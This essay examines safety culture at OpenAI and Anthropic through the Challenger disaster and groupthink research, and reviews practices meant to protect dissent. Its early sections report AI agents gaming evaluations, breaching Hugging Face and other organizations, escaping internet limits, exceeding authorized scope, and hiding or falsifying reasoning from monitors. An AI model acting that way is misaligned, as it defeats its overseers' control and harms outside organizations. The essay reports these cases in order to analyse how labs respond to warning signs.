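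In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI said it had once imagined AGI arriving at a single moment but now expected a series of steadily more useful systems. It wrote that the way to make the next system safe is then to learn from the current one. This works only if the two systems have similar faults and each failure is small enough to recover from.

Miles Brundage, who had left OpenAI by then, objected on X that the document would require people with concerns to show overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and that the company would otherwise keep shipping. Thiokol's engineers had made a similar complaint. They were used to having to prove that a launch was safe, but the night before the Challenger launch they felt they had to prove it was unsafe.

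### David Robinson's objection

David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI around the start of October 2026, knew the company's safety procedures well. He had worked there for three and a half years, helped draft its Preparedness Framework for managing severe risks, and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier-model launches, according to The Indian Express (*OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*).

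In his Atlantic essay, he called iterative deployment trial and error, which "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures," and wrote that the failures were growing as systems became more capable (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026).

His argument holds even if a company learns a lot from its mistakes. If each release is half as likely to fail seriously as the last, but would do five times as much harm if it did, the expected harm still grows 2.5 times with each release.

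| Release | Chance of serious failure | Harm if it fails | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 5% | 5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 2.5% | 25 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 1.25% | 125 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 0.6% | 625 | 3.9 |

By the fifth release, failures are 16 times less likely, but the expected harm is 39 times greater. Staff who count incidents would see steady progress. If the potential harm grew by only half with each release, the expected harm would fall by a quarter each time, and OpenAI's policy would be working. The dispute is therefore partly about whether the likelihood of failure falls faster than the potential harm grows, and nobody has good measurements of either.

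In an NPR interview, WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), Robinson said the policy had worked well for chatbots, but that agents which act in the world need far more rigor than systems did even a few months earlier. He worried most about a system with its own agenda that people would find hard to shut down, though he thought this was still a little way off.

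Globes' *בכיר נוסף עוזב את OpenAI ומזהיר* reports that Robinson cited a warning from Paul Christiano, who had recently joined OpenAI's board, that rapid acceleration in AI capabilities could soon lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control. Because such a failure might leave no chance to correct it, Robinson wanted "something much closer to perfection the first time," as quoted in Drudge Retort's *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*.

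Robinson took nuclear plants and commercial airports as his models. If a tired mechanic checks the wrong box before a flight, other safeguards should prevent a disaster. He said he never met a colleague at OpenAI who came from aviation or nuclear safety. A company with thousands of employees may well have had a few, but Robinson was in charge of its safety reports and would have been among the most likely to meet them.

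Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* points out that those industries learned from disasters that killed thousands of people. Backups can also create false confidence. Engineers accepted damage to the first O-ring partly because there was a second. An aviation expert might help a lab most by asking whether one of its backups has already started to fail.

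Robinson blames a culture of "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise," according to Mint's *'No place to grow artificial minds'*. He doesn't blame his former colleagues, whom he called smart and hardworking people who try to make good choices. His account is close to Vaughan's view of NASA, where competent people accepted a fatal risk without anyone intending to.

OpenAI replied that it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down." It also said it was working more with outside evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring to catch bad behavior earlier in training. Better monitoring would limit the damage from each fault, but it still deals with faults after they appear. The claim about pauses is a better answer to Robinson, and it can be checked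 against the events of that summer and autumn.

According to Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff*, Robinson joined OpenAI in 2023 skeptical of both AI boosters and doomers, but three years later he could no longer rule out the arguments for catastrophe. The writer found him unusually credible for this reason, but also suspected that nobody can work somewhere for three years without absorbing many of its assumptions. If Robinson is right that OpenAI's culture is too optimistic, his alarm didn't come from conforming to it, though he could still have picked it up from other safety staff or from watching the safeguards fail.

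### What staff had seen before the Hugging Face attack

In September 2024, OpenAI's system card for its o1 model described an odd result from a hacking test. The program the model was supposed to attack had failed to start. The model searched the network, found a misconfigured control system and used it to restart the program in a way that revealed the answer. OpenAI wrote that this was "benign and within the range of systems administration and troubleshooting tasks" it expected of models, but also acknowledged that the behavior had key elements of instrumental convergence and power seeking.

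The model harmed nobody, so "benign" fairly described that one event. But OpenAI had noticed a sign of danger, written down why it might matter and accepted it, as NASA's engineers had done with the first burned O-ring. One published example is not enough to conclude that the company's staff had stopped caring about such behavior.

Less than two years later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during another hacking evaluation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) reported that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents attacked mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked.

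Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, three days after it ended. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI found only on July 20 that its agents had probably been responsible. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have recognized the attack while it was happening, so this part of the incident isn't an example of normalization of deviance, in which people see warning signs and get used to them.

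Some evidence suggests that staff were worried earlier. House Democrats' letter to Altman raised the two employees' reported warning about poor monitoring. The commentator Andrew Curran, quoted by IBTimes UK, wrote that attitudes among people he knew at the labs began to shift in June. He attributed this to growing capabilities in internal tests and to models becoming more persistent. His account covers only his acquaintances, so it is weak evidence about the staff as a whole.

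Persistence in an AI agent is hard to monitor because the same behavior can be a warning sign and evidence that the product is working. Customers want an agent that tries another method when the first one fails. An engineer who sees a model get around an obstacle may therefore reasonably record an improvement, even if a safety researcher would want to know why the obstacle was there. This means that even careful staff can overlook a warning sign.

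The companies' explanations also made the incidents sound familiar. OpenAI said its models had broken out to cheat on an evaluation, and researchers had known for years that models cheat on tests. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations and attributed the breaches to misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). Even if both explanations are correct, a team that treats one breach as cheating and another as a configuration error will fix two separate problems and may never ask whether it is running dangerous tests too quickly. Globes reports that Robinson thought lapses at both companies came from a fast and flexible way of working.

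METR focused on what the agents did. No one appears to have published a comparable inquiry into how OpenAI's managers interpreted earlier incidents. The Challenger commission, by contrast, questioned NASA's managers in public. A similar inquiry at OpenAI could show whether staff had seen the risk and accepted it, or had not been looking for it.

### The pauses and the shelved release

OpenAI changed its behavior afterward. On August 18 it announced that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until August 28, according to its post *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

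OpenAI also improved its security, but then had another failure. On September 20, an agent in a training run got around limits on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. The monitoring system was supposed to shut the model down automatically but only alerted staff, according to Infobae's *Líder de seguridad de OpenAI renuncia y critica la cultura* (2026). Robinson cited this failure in his essay.

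| Warning sign in 2026 | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|
| July: agents attack Hugging Face | Two-week pause in some training; its largest planned run stays on hold until August 28 |
| September 20: an agent in training contacts an outside chatbot | Stops that run, then pauses other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools |
| September: GPT-6.1 Astra doesn't reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests | Shelves the public release planned for October |

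OpenAI imposed a broader pause in September than in August, although contacting a chatbot is much less serious than attacking a company. If staff had been normalizing these faults, the response would probably have weakened each time, so this is good evidence that OpenAI had become more sensitive to warning signs, at least for a while. The comparison isn't exact, because the Associated Press linked the September pause to other incidents that summer in which agents had probed US government sites. Public scrutiny had also grown enormously since Coxon's resignation, so executives may have been reacting to the news as much as to the fault.

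The shelved release is stronger evidence. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that the company gave up a planned launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own internal tests. Under pure trial and error, it would have released the model and waited for it to cause trouble for customers. But a model that exceeds its instructions would also have been hard to sell, so the company had both safety and commercial reasons to shelve it. A better test would be a model that customers badly wanted and that failed only a safety test.

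None of this shows that the change will last. NASA stopped flying shuttles for 32 months after the Challenger accident. In 2003, 17 years after that accident, it lost Columbia and another seven people after a piece of insulating foam struck the wing during launch. Investigators found that foam had come off on more than 80 percent of the flights for which they had pictures, and that NASA had come to regard it as a maintenance problem. OpenAI's staff might relax much sooner, since many of them are new and they release models far more often than NASA launched shuttles.

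### Models that may never be released

By November, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had moved beyond arguing about individual launches and were debating whether to train new models at all and whether to keep future frontier models inside the companies. Mills reported on November 24 that recent advances in reasoning had shocked researchers, and that some unreleased models had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests.

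Several employees told Mills that executives had become out of touch with the severity of the risks, and some feared they would choose profit over safety. Executives could easily lose touch without being greedy. Vaughan described "structural secrecy" at NASA, where specialization and layers of management kept people from seeing what others knew. A researcher at a lab may spend a week reading transcripts of a model that deceived its testers, while the executive reads one line about it in a launch review. But the executives were talking about the danger. Altman had called his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while. The employees may be complaining more about their leaders' decisions than about how much their leaders know about the risks.

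OpenAI told Mills it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it had delayed pretraining of a recent model to allow for more security and might slow down again even if that put it at a disadvantage. Its spokesperson added, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The models that attacked Hugging Face over the summer were unreleased, which supports this claim.

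A policy of keeping the best models internal would also remove much of the case for iterative deployment. Outsiders could no longer find faults that the company had missed, and society would have less time to adapt. The company's staff would have to notice and interpret nearly all the warning signs themselves.

Those signs may be getting harder to see. Mills's sources said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for human monitors. NASA's engineers could measure how much of an O-ring had burned away because the boosters were recovered after each flight. But a lab engineer who finds nothing wrong in a hundred transcripts may conclude that the model is safe when it has only left out the reasoning that would worry her.

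## Whether groupthink is the right explanation

In the early 1970s, Irving Janis used "groupthink" to mean one particular way for a group to go wrong, with its own causes and warning signs. An engineer who wrongly concludes from a hundred transcripts that a model is safe may have made the mistake on her own. Her whole team's agreement wouldn't be enough to make it groupthink.

### Janis's theory

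Janis wanted to know how some of the most talented people in the American government had approved the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, a disastrous attempt by US-backed exiles to overthrow Fidel Castro in Cuba. *Groupthink*, an early draft of his account, defines groupthink as the way people think when the search for agreement in a close-knit group overrides a realistic look at the alternatives.

He later expanded this into a causal chain, which Aldag and Fuller set out in full, as do Rose (2011), in *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory*:

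- Preconditions. The group must be fairly close-knit. The danger grows if it has little contact with outsiders, a leader who pushes his own solution, no methodical procedures, or members with similar backgrounds and beliefs. Stress adds to it, either from an outside threat with little hope of a better plan than the leader's, or from low confidence after recent failures, a very hard task or a moral dilemma.
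- Symptoms. The group overestimates itself, through an illusion of invulnerability and an unquestioned belief in its own morality. It closes its mind, by explaining away warnings and stereotyping its opponents. It also presses for uniformity, through self-censorship, an illusion of unanimity, pressure on dissenters and "mindguards," members who shield the others from unwelcome information.
- Decision faults. The group considers too few alternatives and too few objectives, doesn't examine the risks of its favorite option and doesn't reconsider the options it rejected. It searches poorly for information, prefers facts that support its choice and makes no contingency plan.

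Robert Kennedy acted as a mindguard at a birthday party for his wife. He took aside Arthur Schlesinger, an adviser who opposed the invasion, told him the president had made up his mind, and added, "Don't push it any further."

Janis distinguished groupthink from fear. He thought that members of a close-knit group stop criticizing its plans because they have absorbed its norms, usually without noticing, and that they worry less about punishment as they grow closer. An engineer who still thinks critically but says nothing because she has $2 million in unvested stock is therefore not an example of groupthink.

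Janis's own cases are less clear-cut. Schlesinger objected in a memo, kept quiet in the meetings and bitterly reproached himself afterward, so he hadn't absorbed the group's view. Experiments are also hard to interpret, because counting the facts people withhold doesn't show whether they were afraid to share them or had stopped thinking they mattered. Leana's finding that strangers censored themselves more than teammates did doesn't necessarily contradict the theory, since Janis expected strangers to be more afraid of one another.

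### How well the theory has held up

Janis thought closeness mattered most, but this part of the theory has the weakest support. Esser reviewed 11 laboratory studies in 1998 and found little or no evidence that closer groups showed more symptoms of groupthink. He also cites a meta-analysis of nine experiments in which close-knit groups made no worse decisions overall. It found tentative signs of worse decisions in larger groups that people joined because they liked one another rather than because they were committed to the task. If that holds outside the laboratory, a team of friends and housemates is more at risk of bad decisions than a team whose members share only a belief in their work.

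Esser found better evidence that directive leaders do harm and some evidence that poor procedures do. Only one experiment had tested isolation from outsiders, with mixed results. He concluded that it was too early to accept or reject the theory as a whole.

*Assessing political group dynamics* (Tetlock, Peterson and colleagues, 1992) is the most thorough test of groupthink on real decisions. The researchers used a Q-sort, in which a rater arranges a set of statements from least to most accurate, to describe how the groups behind ten government decisions had behaved, according to books and articles about them. They then compared each description with an ideal pattern of groupthink and with patterns for other kinds of good and bad decision-making.

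According to Esser, the results confirmed Janis's classification of his seven original cases, five as groupthink and two as careful decisions. The British cabinet's appeasement of Nazi Germany also fitted the groupthink pattern. The failed attempt to rescue American hostages from Iran in 1980 did not, so a group can apparently think carefully and still fail. Poor structure and procedures were strongly linked to the search for agreement, but closeness among members and stress were not. However, the historians the team relied on knew how each decision had turned out, which may have influenced how they described the groups.

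Aldag and Fuller make a similar criticism of the whole field. Researchers have mostly picked famous disasters and then looked for groupthink in them, and people who know that a decision ended badly tend to infer that the process was bad too. For example, finding that 60 percent of failing executive teams have a domineering leader would not link such leaders to failure if 60 percent of successful teams had one too. Janis included two successes, but two are too few to solve this problem.

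Peterson, Owens and colleagues (1998), in *Group Dynamics in Top Management Teams*, studied the leaders of seven large American companies during a period of success and a period of failure. The failing teams resembled the groupthink pattern, but patterns from other theories matched the failures better. Successful teams were often close-knit, took risks and had strong, opinionated leaders, while failing teams sometimes argued until they split into factions. These results are the most relevant to AI labs because the teams ran companies. The results mean that a forceful chief executive with loyal lieutenants is weak evidence of groupthink.

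In 2000 Won-Woo Park tried to test nearly the whole theory at once, with 64 teams of four students. Aldag (2022) reports in *Groupthink* that two of Park's 23 predictions were confirmed and that seven significant results were the opposite of what the theory predicts. Rose points out that the students had nothing at stake and hardly knew one another, so Park may have tested the theory on groups it was never meant to describe. But after half a century, its defenders have no comparable experiment that supports it.

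Researchers still disagree about how to interpret the evidence on groupthink. *Twenty Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research* (Turner and Pratkanis, 1998) introduced a collection of papers that drew on the same evidence but covered the full range of opinion. Aldag doesn't object to using "groupthink" to mean that a group relies too much on agreement, but he notes that psychologists had described this well before Janis. Anyone who uses the word in that sense can't claim support from the rest of the theory.

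### The labs, symptom by symptom

Janis developed his theory for small groups that make decisions, such as a president and his advisers. OpenAI and Anthropic each employ thousands of people, most of whom have no say in whether to release a model. The theory could apply to an executive team, a board or a committee that reviews launches, but these are the groups outsiders know least about. Some researchers have applied it to larger groups, including the baseball umpires who planned a mass resignation in 1999, but among thousands of people it is hard to say who belongs to the close-knit group the theory describes.

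The symptoms are also mostly private. Outsiders can't see an illusion of unanimity, and asking people about it doesn't work very well either. Esser describes a commercial questionnaire with five questions for each symptom. The reliability of these sets ranged from 0.02 to 0.46, where 1 is perfect, so answers to questions about the same symptom were weakly correlated at best.

The preconditions are easier to check:

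| Precondition | Evidence for | Evidence against | Status at the labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close-knit group | Friendships, shared houses and long-standing ties among some staff | Rapid growth; most Anthropic staff joined after 2024 | Likely in some teams, not in whole companies |
| Little contact with outsiders | Secrecy about unreleased models | Outside evaluators; staff of rival labs organize together | Partly met |
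| Leader who pushes a solution | Altman told staff, "You don't get to weigh in on that" | Some staff criticize their leaders by name and keep their jobs | Varies; unknown for most executive meetings |
| No methodical procedures | A reported launch in India without a required safety review | Written safety frameworks and published reports on new models | Procedures exist; how closely labs follow them is unknown |
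| Similar backgrounds and beliefs | Shared reading; interviews that test cultural fit | Signers of "Pacing the Frontier" disagreed widely about the danger | Mixed |
| Outside threat, no better plan in sight | Fear of rival labs and of China | Many staff support a coordinated slowdown | Threat present; lack of alternatives doubtful |
| Low confidence or a moral dilemma | Building a technology that some staff think could kill everyone | Fast technical progress and soaring valuations | Dilemma present for some; confidence unknown |

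The evidence on symptoms is thinner, and much of it comes from OpenAI:

| Symptom | Evidence for | Evidence against | Status at the labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illusion of invulnerability | Robinson's account of "unimpeded optimism" at OpenAI | Leaders warn of extinction; OpenAI paused training and shelved a model | Doubtful |
| Belief in the group's morality | "Better us than someone worse" | Staff who say their own lab is acting irresponsibly | Some evidence |
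| Explaining away warnings | Labs attributed break-ins to cheating and configuration errors | Those explanations may be right; OpenAI's pauses grew broader | Unknown |
| Stereotyping opponents | "Doomer" as an insult; Coxon's remark about paranoia toward China | Joint letters by employees of competing labs | Mixed |
| Self-censorship | Anonymous signatures in 2024 | Employees who post their risk estimates under their own names | Present, but often caused by fear |
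| Illusion of unanimity | 97 percent of OpenAI's staff signed the 2023 letter | Open disagreement in 2026 | Unknown; nobody has asked staff what they think colleagues believe |
| Pressure on dissenters | OpenAI's former threat to vested equity; the disputed dismissals of 2026 | Achiam criticized OpenAI in public and kept his job | Present at OpenAI; little evidence elsewhere |
| Mindguards | Murati told Leike to stop pressing for promised compute | She may have been telling him the truth about the chips | One possible case |

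Of Janis's symptoms of groupthink, the illusion of invulnerability fits worst, because OpenAI admitted when it announced its Superalignment team that it had no way to control superintelligent AI. Admiral Kimmel's staff at Pearl Harbor, one of Janis's examples, laughed about the Japanese aircraft carriers they had lost track of. AI researchers also joke about their own deaths, but those who joke about their p(doom) have at least estimated the probability of catastrophe. But a company can admit to a general danger and still be overconfident about the model it plans to release next week, and its announcements wouldn't show that overconfidence.

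Self-censorship is the best documented of Janis's eight symptoms of groupthink, but the evidence is mostly of people staying quiet out of fear. Daniel Kokotajlo said the OpenAI employees who signed the 2024 letter anonymously did so because they feared retaliation, NZ Herald reported. Those employees knew they had doubts. By Janis's definition, groupthink would be more likely among colleagues who saw no reason to sign, but the letter gives no way to tell them apart from people who had thought about it carefully and disagreed.

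Janis required practically all the symptoms, along with the preconditions and the decision faults, before he would call something groupthink. Nobody has shown this for any lab. Other researchers accept a looser match, but they can then disagree about the same case even when the evidence is good. The Challenger accident had a public inquiry with sworn testimony, yet one group of researchers found all eight symptoms in it, Esser found five, and a later researcher cited by Rose decided that it wasn't groupthink. Someone who diagnoses OpenAI from news reports and resignation letters has much less evidence than that.

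The OpenAI board that dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 may fit the theory better than any other group at a lab. It was small and secretive, and it decided under stress. Sutskever's memo drew heavily on one executive's evidence, which looks like a poor search for information, and the directors didn't have much of a contingency plan when the staff revolted. But they had practical reasons for secrecy, four people can plan badly without groupthink, and there is no public record of their discussions that would reveal self-censorship or pressure on a doubter.

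### Two opposite accusations

Suppose an engineer at an AI lab tells a friend that AI might kill everyone but keeps working on it. Some critics blame groupthink among her colleagues for what she said, while others blame it for her continuing to work on AI.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, doubts that the labs are close to superintelligence. He argues that language models lack a reliable understanding of the world and that making them bigger won't fix this. He still thinks AI can do harm, and he signed the 2023 letter that asked for a six-month pause. He complains that the industry bet enormous sums on one idea and treated people who questioned it as cranks.

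Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres focus more on the belief's origins. In a 2024 paper, "The TESCREAL Bundle," they traced the pursuit of AGI to a family of movements including transhumanism, rationalism and effective altruism, and linked these to 20th-century eugenics. They argued that hopes of an AI utopia and fears of extinction grew from the same ideas, and that both distract people from the harm AI companies do now. Torres, a philosopher who was once part of this community, has compared its beliefs to a religion.

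The argument that alarm about AI risk is groupthink assumes that the evidence for imminent superintelligence is weak, and that the people who believe in it agree for some other reason, such as friendship, shared reading or the wish to belong. The second assumption is plausible for some staff, since people who already agree tend to move further in the same direction when they talk. The first has become harder to defend because AI progress has outpaced some cautious forecasts, although a few of the labs' own predictions gave dates that were too early. People can also believe something true for social reasons, so tracing a belief to a movement doesn't refute it.

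Many safety advocates believe the danger is real and accuse lab staff of reassuring one another that their own work is acceptable. After OpenAI closed its Superalignment team, a Lawfare writer concluded that the best explanation was that the company no longer took catastrophic risk seriously. Some advocates tell promising engineers never to join a frontier lab, because they think the lab will gradually change how newcomers think, whatever their original intentions.

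This accusation also assumes two things that lab staff could dispute, that the work is too dangerous to justify and that staff accept it because their colleagues do rather than because they have weighed the alternatives. The advocates' best evidence is that people at several competing companies all seem to believe that their own company is the one that will use its power well. They can't all be working for the most careful lab. This coincidence is suspicious, but it proves less than it seems to, because each of them could still be right that the world is better off with their company in the race than without it.

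Both groups of critics therefore have to settle a question about AI before they can turn to psychology. The engineer's fear on Sunday is good judgment if superintelligence is near, and her decision to go to work on Monday is good judgment if her lab really does make the outcome safer. Critics who call either one groupthink are assuming that she is wrong and then explaining why she made the mistake.

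Staff and companies answer both charges by saying that people argue about these questions all the time. An OpenAI spokesperson said in 2024 that the company agreed "rigorous debate is crucial," Platformer reported. A company accused of silencing people would say this whether or not it was true, but the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026 also described open disagreement there.

But a group can tolerate a lot of argument and still protect its main assumptions. Janis describes how Lyndon Johnson's advisers "domesticated" people who doubted the Vietnam War. A doubter was welcome as long as he kept his criticism away from outsiders and didn't question the premises of earlier decisions. Johnson used to greet one doubter, Bill Moyers, with "Well, here comes Mr. Stop-the-Bombing." A safety researcher whose colleagues fondly call her the team's doomer may be in a similar position.

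By this standard, the labs were more open in 2026 than Johnson's inner circle. While he still worked at OpenAI, Balesni told the public that AI might well kill all humans, and staff at other labs urged their executives to pause development, which challenges the labs' premises about as directly as an employee can. The dismissals may be evidence against this openness, though OpenAI's reasons are disputed. If it fired Balesni for talking too much to outside safety organizations, it was enforcing the first of Johnson's two conditions.

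### Other reasons why colleagues agree, or seem to

Staff may agree because they have all seen the same strong evidence. If so, outsiders with the same access should reach similar conclusions, and opinions should change when new test results contradict them. Groupthink predicts neither, because outsiders aren't under the group's influence and the group would ignore unwelcome results. Anthropic has given METR's staff something close to an employee's access, but most of them were already worried about AI. Giving a skeptical academic three months with the unreleased models would be a much better test.

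Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, thinks most of his colleagues don't have strong beliefs about where their work is leading. He was replying online to someone astonished that people could work together every day, see the same evidence and disagree about whether it might end in human extinction. Gao found this normal, and doubted that the average Amazon employee has firm opinions about the future of delivery drones. He argued that people avoid projects they consider hopeless and like to work on something fashionable, but otherwise care about their pay, their families and whether their colleagues are pleasant. On this view, deep philosophical disagreements can go unsettled at work even without a taboo.

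He also pointed out that leaders find it very hard to make employees believe any particular thing. He wrote that keeping a common culture takes constant effort once a company has more than about ten people, and that OpenAI had roughly doubled in size every year he had been there. New arrivals from Google and Amazon brought their old habits and stuck together in their own groups. OpenAI's headcounts since 2023 fit the growth he described.

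If Gao is right, an anonymous survey should find that many people have no firm estimate of catastrophic risk, and that answers depend heavily on where people worked before. If groupthink is the right explanation, the answers should be confident and similar wherever people worked before. Some evidence supports Gao. In 2020, when OpenAI was small enough for everyone to know everyone, its staff gave widely varying dates for AGI. Most employees of the big labs also didn't sign "Pacing the Frontier." Jasmine Sun's interviews are evidence against Gao's view, since nearly all the researchers she questioned expected great upheaval and found it frightening. But she talked mostly to researchers, and Gao was describing a whole company.

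Indifference may also be a result of culture rather than a competing explanation. Gao acknowledged that many people who fear extinction refuse to join OpenAI, and that those who care a great deal often become stressed and leave. He thought most left because they felt sidelined or unhappy. A reader replied that a company that makes worried people feel this way in effect filters them out. This objection is fair, particularly at OpenAI, where belief in the importance of AGI was once the main reason to join. An engineer who has never thought much about extinction is under no pressure to agree with anyone, but she may have her job partly because someone who had thought about it turned the job down.

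If recruitment explains the agreement, new employees should already hold the common view in their first week and hardly change it afterward, whereas groupthink should take time to develop. If money explains it, staff with the most unvested stock should sound the most comfortable with the work, and less comfortable after they sell. Money and careers deserve attention because a similar motive may explain the cases from which Janis built his theory. Roderick Kramer reexamined the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam in 1998 using newly declassified documents, and concluded that Kennedy and Johnson had worried less about harmony among their advisers than about how much each option would hurt them politically.

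## Practices meant to protect disagreement, and whether they work

Staff agree or stay quiet for different reasons, and a practice that addresses one reason may do nothing about another. An anonymous hotline, for example, does not help an engineer who has absorbed her team's assumptions and has nothing to report. The table lists each main practice with the problems it addresses and its status at the frontier labs in December 2026.

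| Problem | Practice | Status at the labs | Public evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaking is costly | Anonymous reporting lines, whistleblower law | In place | Almost none |
| Staff misjudge what colleagues think | Anonymous polls whose results staff can see | Some polls about models' abilities | None on how worried staff are |
| Staff hear mostly from one another | Outside evaluators inside the company | Early stages at Anthropic and OpenAI | Work has begun |
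| People defer to a leader or a majority | Assigned critics, written estimates before meetings, leaders who speak last | No published rules | None |
| Staff have no formal say | Elected representatives | Proposal only | None |

### Assigned critics and sincere ones

Janis recommended that groups appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the plan they favor. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubted that an appointed critic could replace a sincere one. She describes one of her experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). Each participant considered a compensation case and learned that two other people also favored a low award. A third person either agreed with them or argued for a high award. Some participants believed this dissenter was sincere, and others knew the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The researchers scripted the messages, so both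 kinds of dissenter made identical arguments.

Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. The devil's advocate mainly prompted them to think of more support for their original opinion. But participants didn't know what the advocate really believed. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) tested whether that mattered. Some groups knew that the advocate believed the assigned argument, some knew that the advocate disbelieved it, and some didn't know either way. This time the researchers judged groups by the number and quality of their solutions. Groups with a sincere dissenter did better than groups with any of the three kinds of devil's advocate, even the one who believed the argument.

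Nemeth said in a Behavioral Scientist interview, *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, that people can't really argue with someone who is pretending. A lab that appoints an engineer to argue against every release might therefore become more confident in its releases without becoming more careful. It needs to hear from a colleague who actually thinks the release is a mistake, but that colleague may have good reasons to keep quiet.

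Other experiments have found better results with assigned critics. In 1986, David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan compared groups that simply sought consensus with groups that used either a devil's advocate or dialectical inquiry, in which one side builds a rival plan from opposite assumptions. Both methods led to better recommendations than consensus, but people in the consensus groups were happier with their decisions and more willing to work together again. That may be why companies abandon such methods. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro compared the two methods in 25 groups. The groups with a devil's advocate made better assumptions but took longer to plan, whereas the 1986 study had found better assumptions with dialectical inquiry.

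These experiments suggest that an assigned critic is often better than none but worse than a sincere one. However, the experiments lasted hours at most, while a sincere critic at a lab has to keep working with the same people.

### Estimates before the meeting

If a leader speaks last, her staff can say what they think before they know what she wants. In Leana's study, when the leader announced a preferred option early, teams tended to go along with it, so speaking order probably matters. Even then, the second person to speak has heard the first, so a committee can also have everyone write down an estimate before anyone speaks.

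The benefit depends on how far people make the same mistakes. If each of n estimates has a typical error of σ, and any two people's errors have a correlation of ρ, the typical error of their average is

σ × √[1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ]

Suppose nine reviewers estimate the chance that a model will fail in use, and each is typically off by 12 percentage points. If their errors are unrelated, their average is typically off by only 4 points. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average is typically off by about 9 points, so most of the benefit of asking nine people is lost. Having reviewers write down their estimates before they meet prevents the meeting from raising the correlation, but it doesn't remove any correlation that comes from all nine having read the same essay.

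In 2011 Jan Lorenz and colleagues published an experiment in which 144 students in Zurich answered each factual question five times and earned money for accuracy. Students who saw other people's answers between rounds gave more similar estimates and grew more confident, but the groups became no more accurate. In a larger study in 2017, Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola found that groups did improve when people saw the answers of a few peers and nobody had special influence. When one person influenced everyone, the result depended on where that person's estimate lay. A launch meeting with the chief executive in the room is more like the arrangement with one influential person.

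Discussion is still useful after people have committed to an answer. In the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, people answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. Gene Rowe and George Wright found in a 1999 review that Delphi groups were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, less accurate in one and tied in two.

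Reviewers should write down their reasons as well as their numbers, because groups tend to discuss what everyone already knows. In 1985 Garold Stasser and William Titus had student groups choose among candidates for student president. When every member had all the facts, over 80 percent of groups picked the best candidate, but when the researchers divided the facts among members, fewer than a quarter did. If only one safety researcher has read three worrying transcripts, a launch meeting could end without anyone asking about them.

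No frontier lab appears to have published a rule requiring reviewers to record their estimates before discussing a launch, or requiring the most senior person to speak last. Some teams may do both informally. Both practices take almost no time or money, so a lab could try them in half of its launch reviews and compare the objections people raise in each half.

### Polls that staff can see

An anonymous poll corrects pluralistic ignorance only if staff learn the result. The best evidence that learning what peers think can change behavior comes from a very different setting, a 2020 study in which Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott surveyed about 500 married men in Riyadh. Most privately supported women working outside the home but underestimated how many of the other men did. The researchers told a random half of them the true figure. Of those men, 32 percent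 signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 23 percent of the rest.

The poll had this effect because support was more common than people thought. A poll at a lab could instead show worried employees that they have fewer allies than they had hoped, and they might then say less. It would still be worth doing, because they would be responding to what their colleagues actually think.

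Labs poll staff about what their models can do. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic, in its February 2026 risk report, judged Claude Opus 4.6's capabilities mainly from a survey of 16 employees. The model had scored too high on most of the relevant tests for them to be informative. An employee who answered that the model could easily replace an entry-level researcher was telling the company that its risks were higher, and with so few respondents, colleagues might guess who had said so.

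### Hotlines

OpenAI set up an anonymous hotline in 2024 and, in October of that year, published its policy on raising concerns. AIWI notes that publication followed the revelations about the company's agreements with departing staff. In its 2024 scaling policy, Anthropic promised employees a way to report possible breaches anonymously to the officer in charge of the policy, protection from retaliation, and a route to the board if the complaint was about that officer. In 2026 Anthropic removed its pledge to pause. Because the reporting channel covers breaches of the policy, it doesn't cover an employee's concern that the current policy is too weak.

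Neither company appears to have published how many reports it receives, how many it upholds, or what happens to the people who make them. The public evidence therefore shows only that both channels formally exist. Such limited disclosure is common in the industry. According to *Call on AI Companies*, a 2025 appeal for transparency, five of the six AI companies it examined had not published their whistleblowing policies, while companies such as the chip-equipment maker ASML and Tata Steel had.

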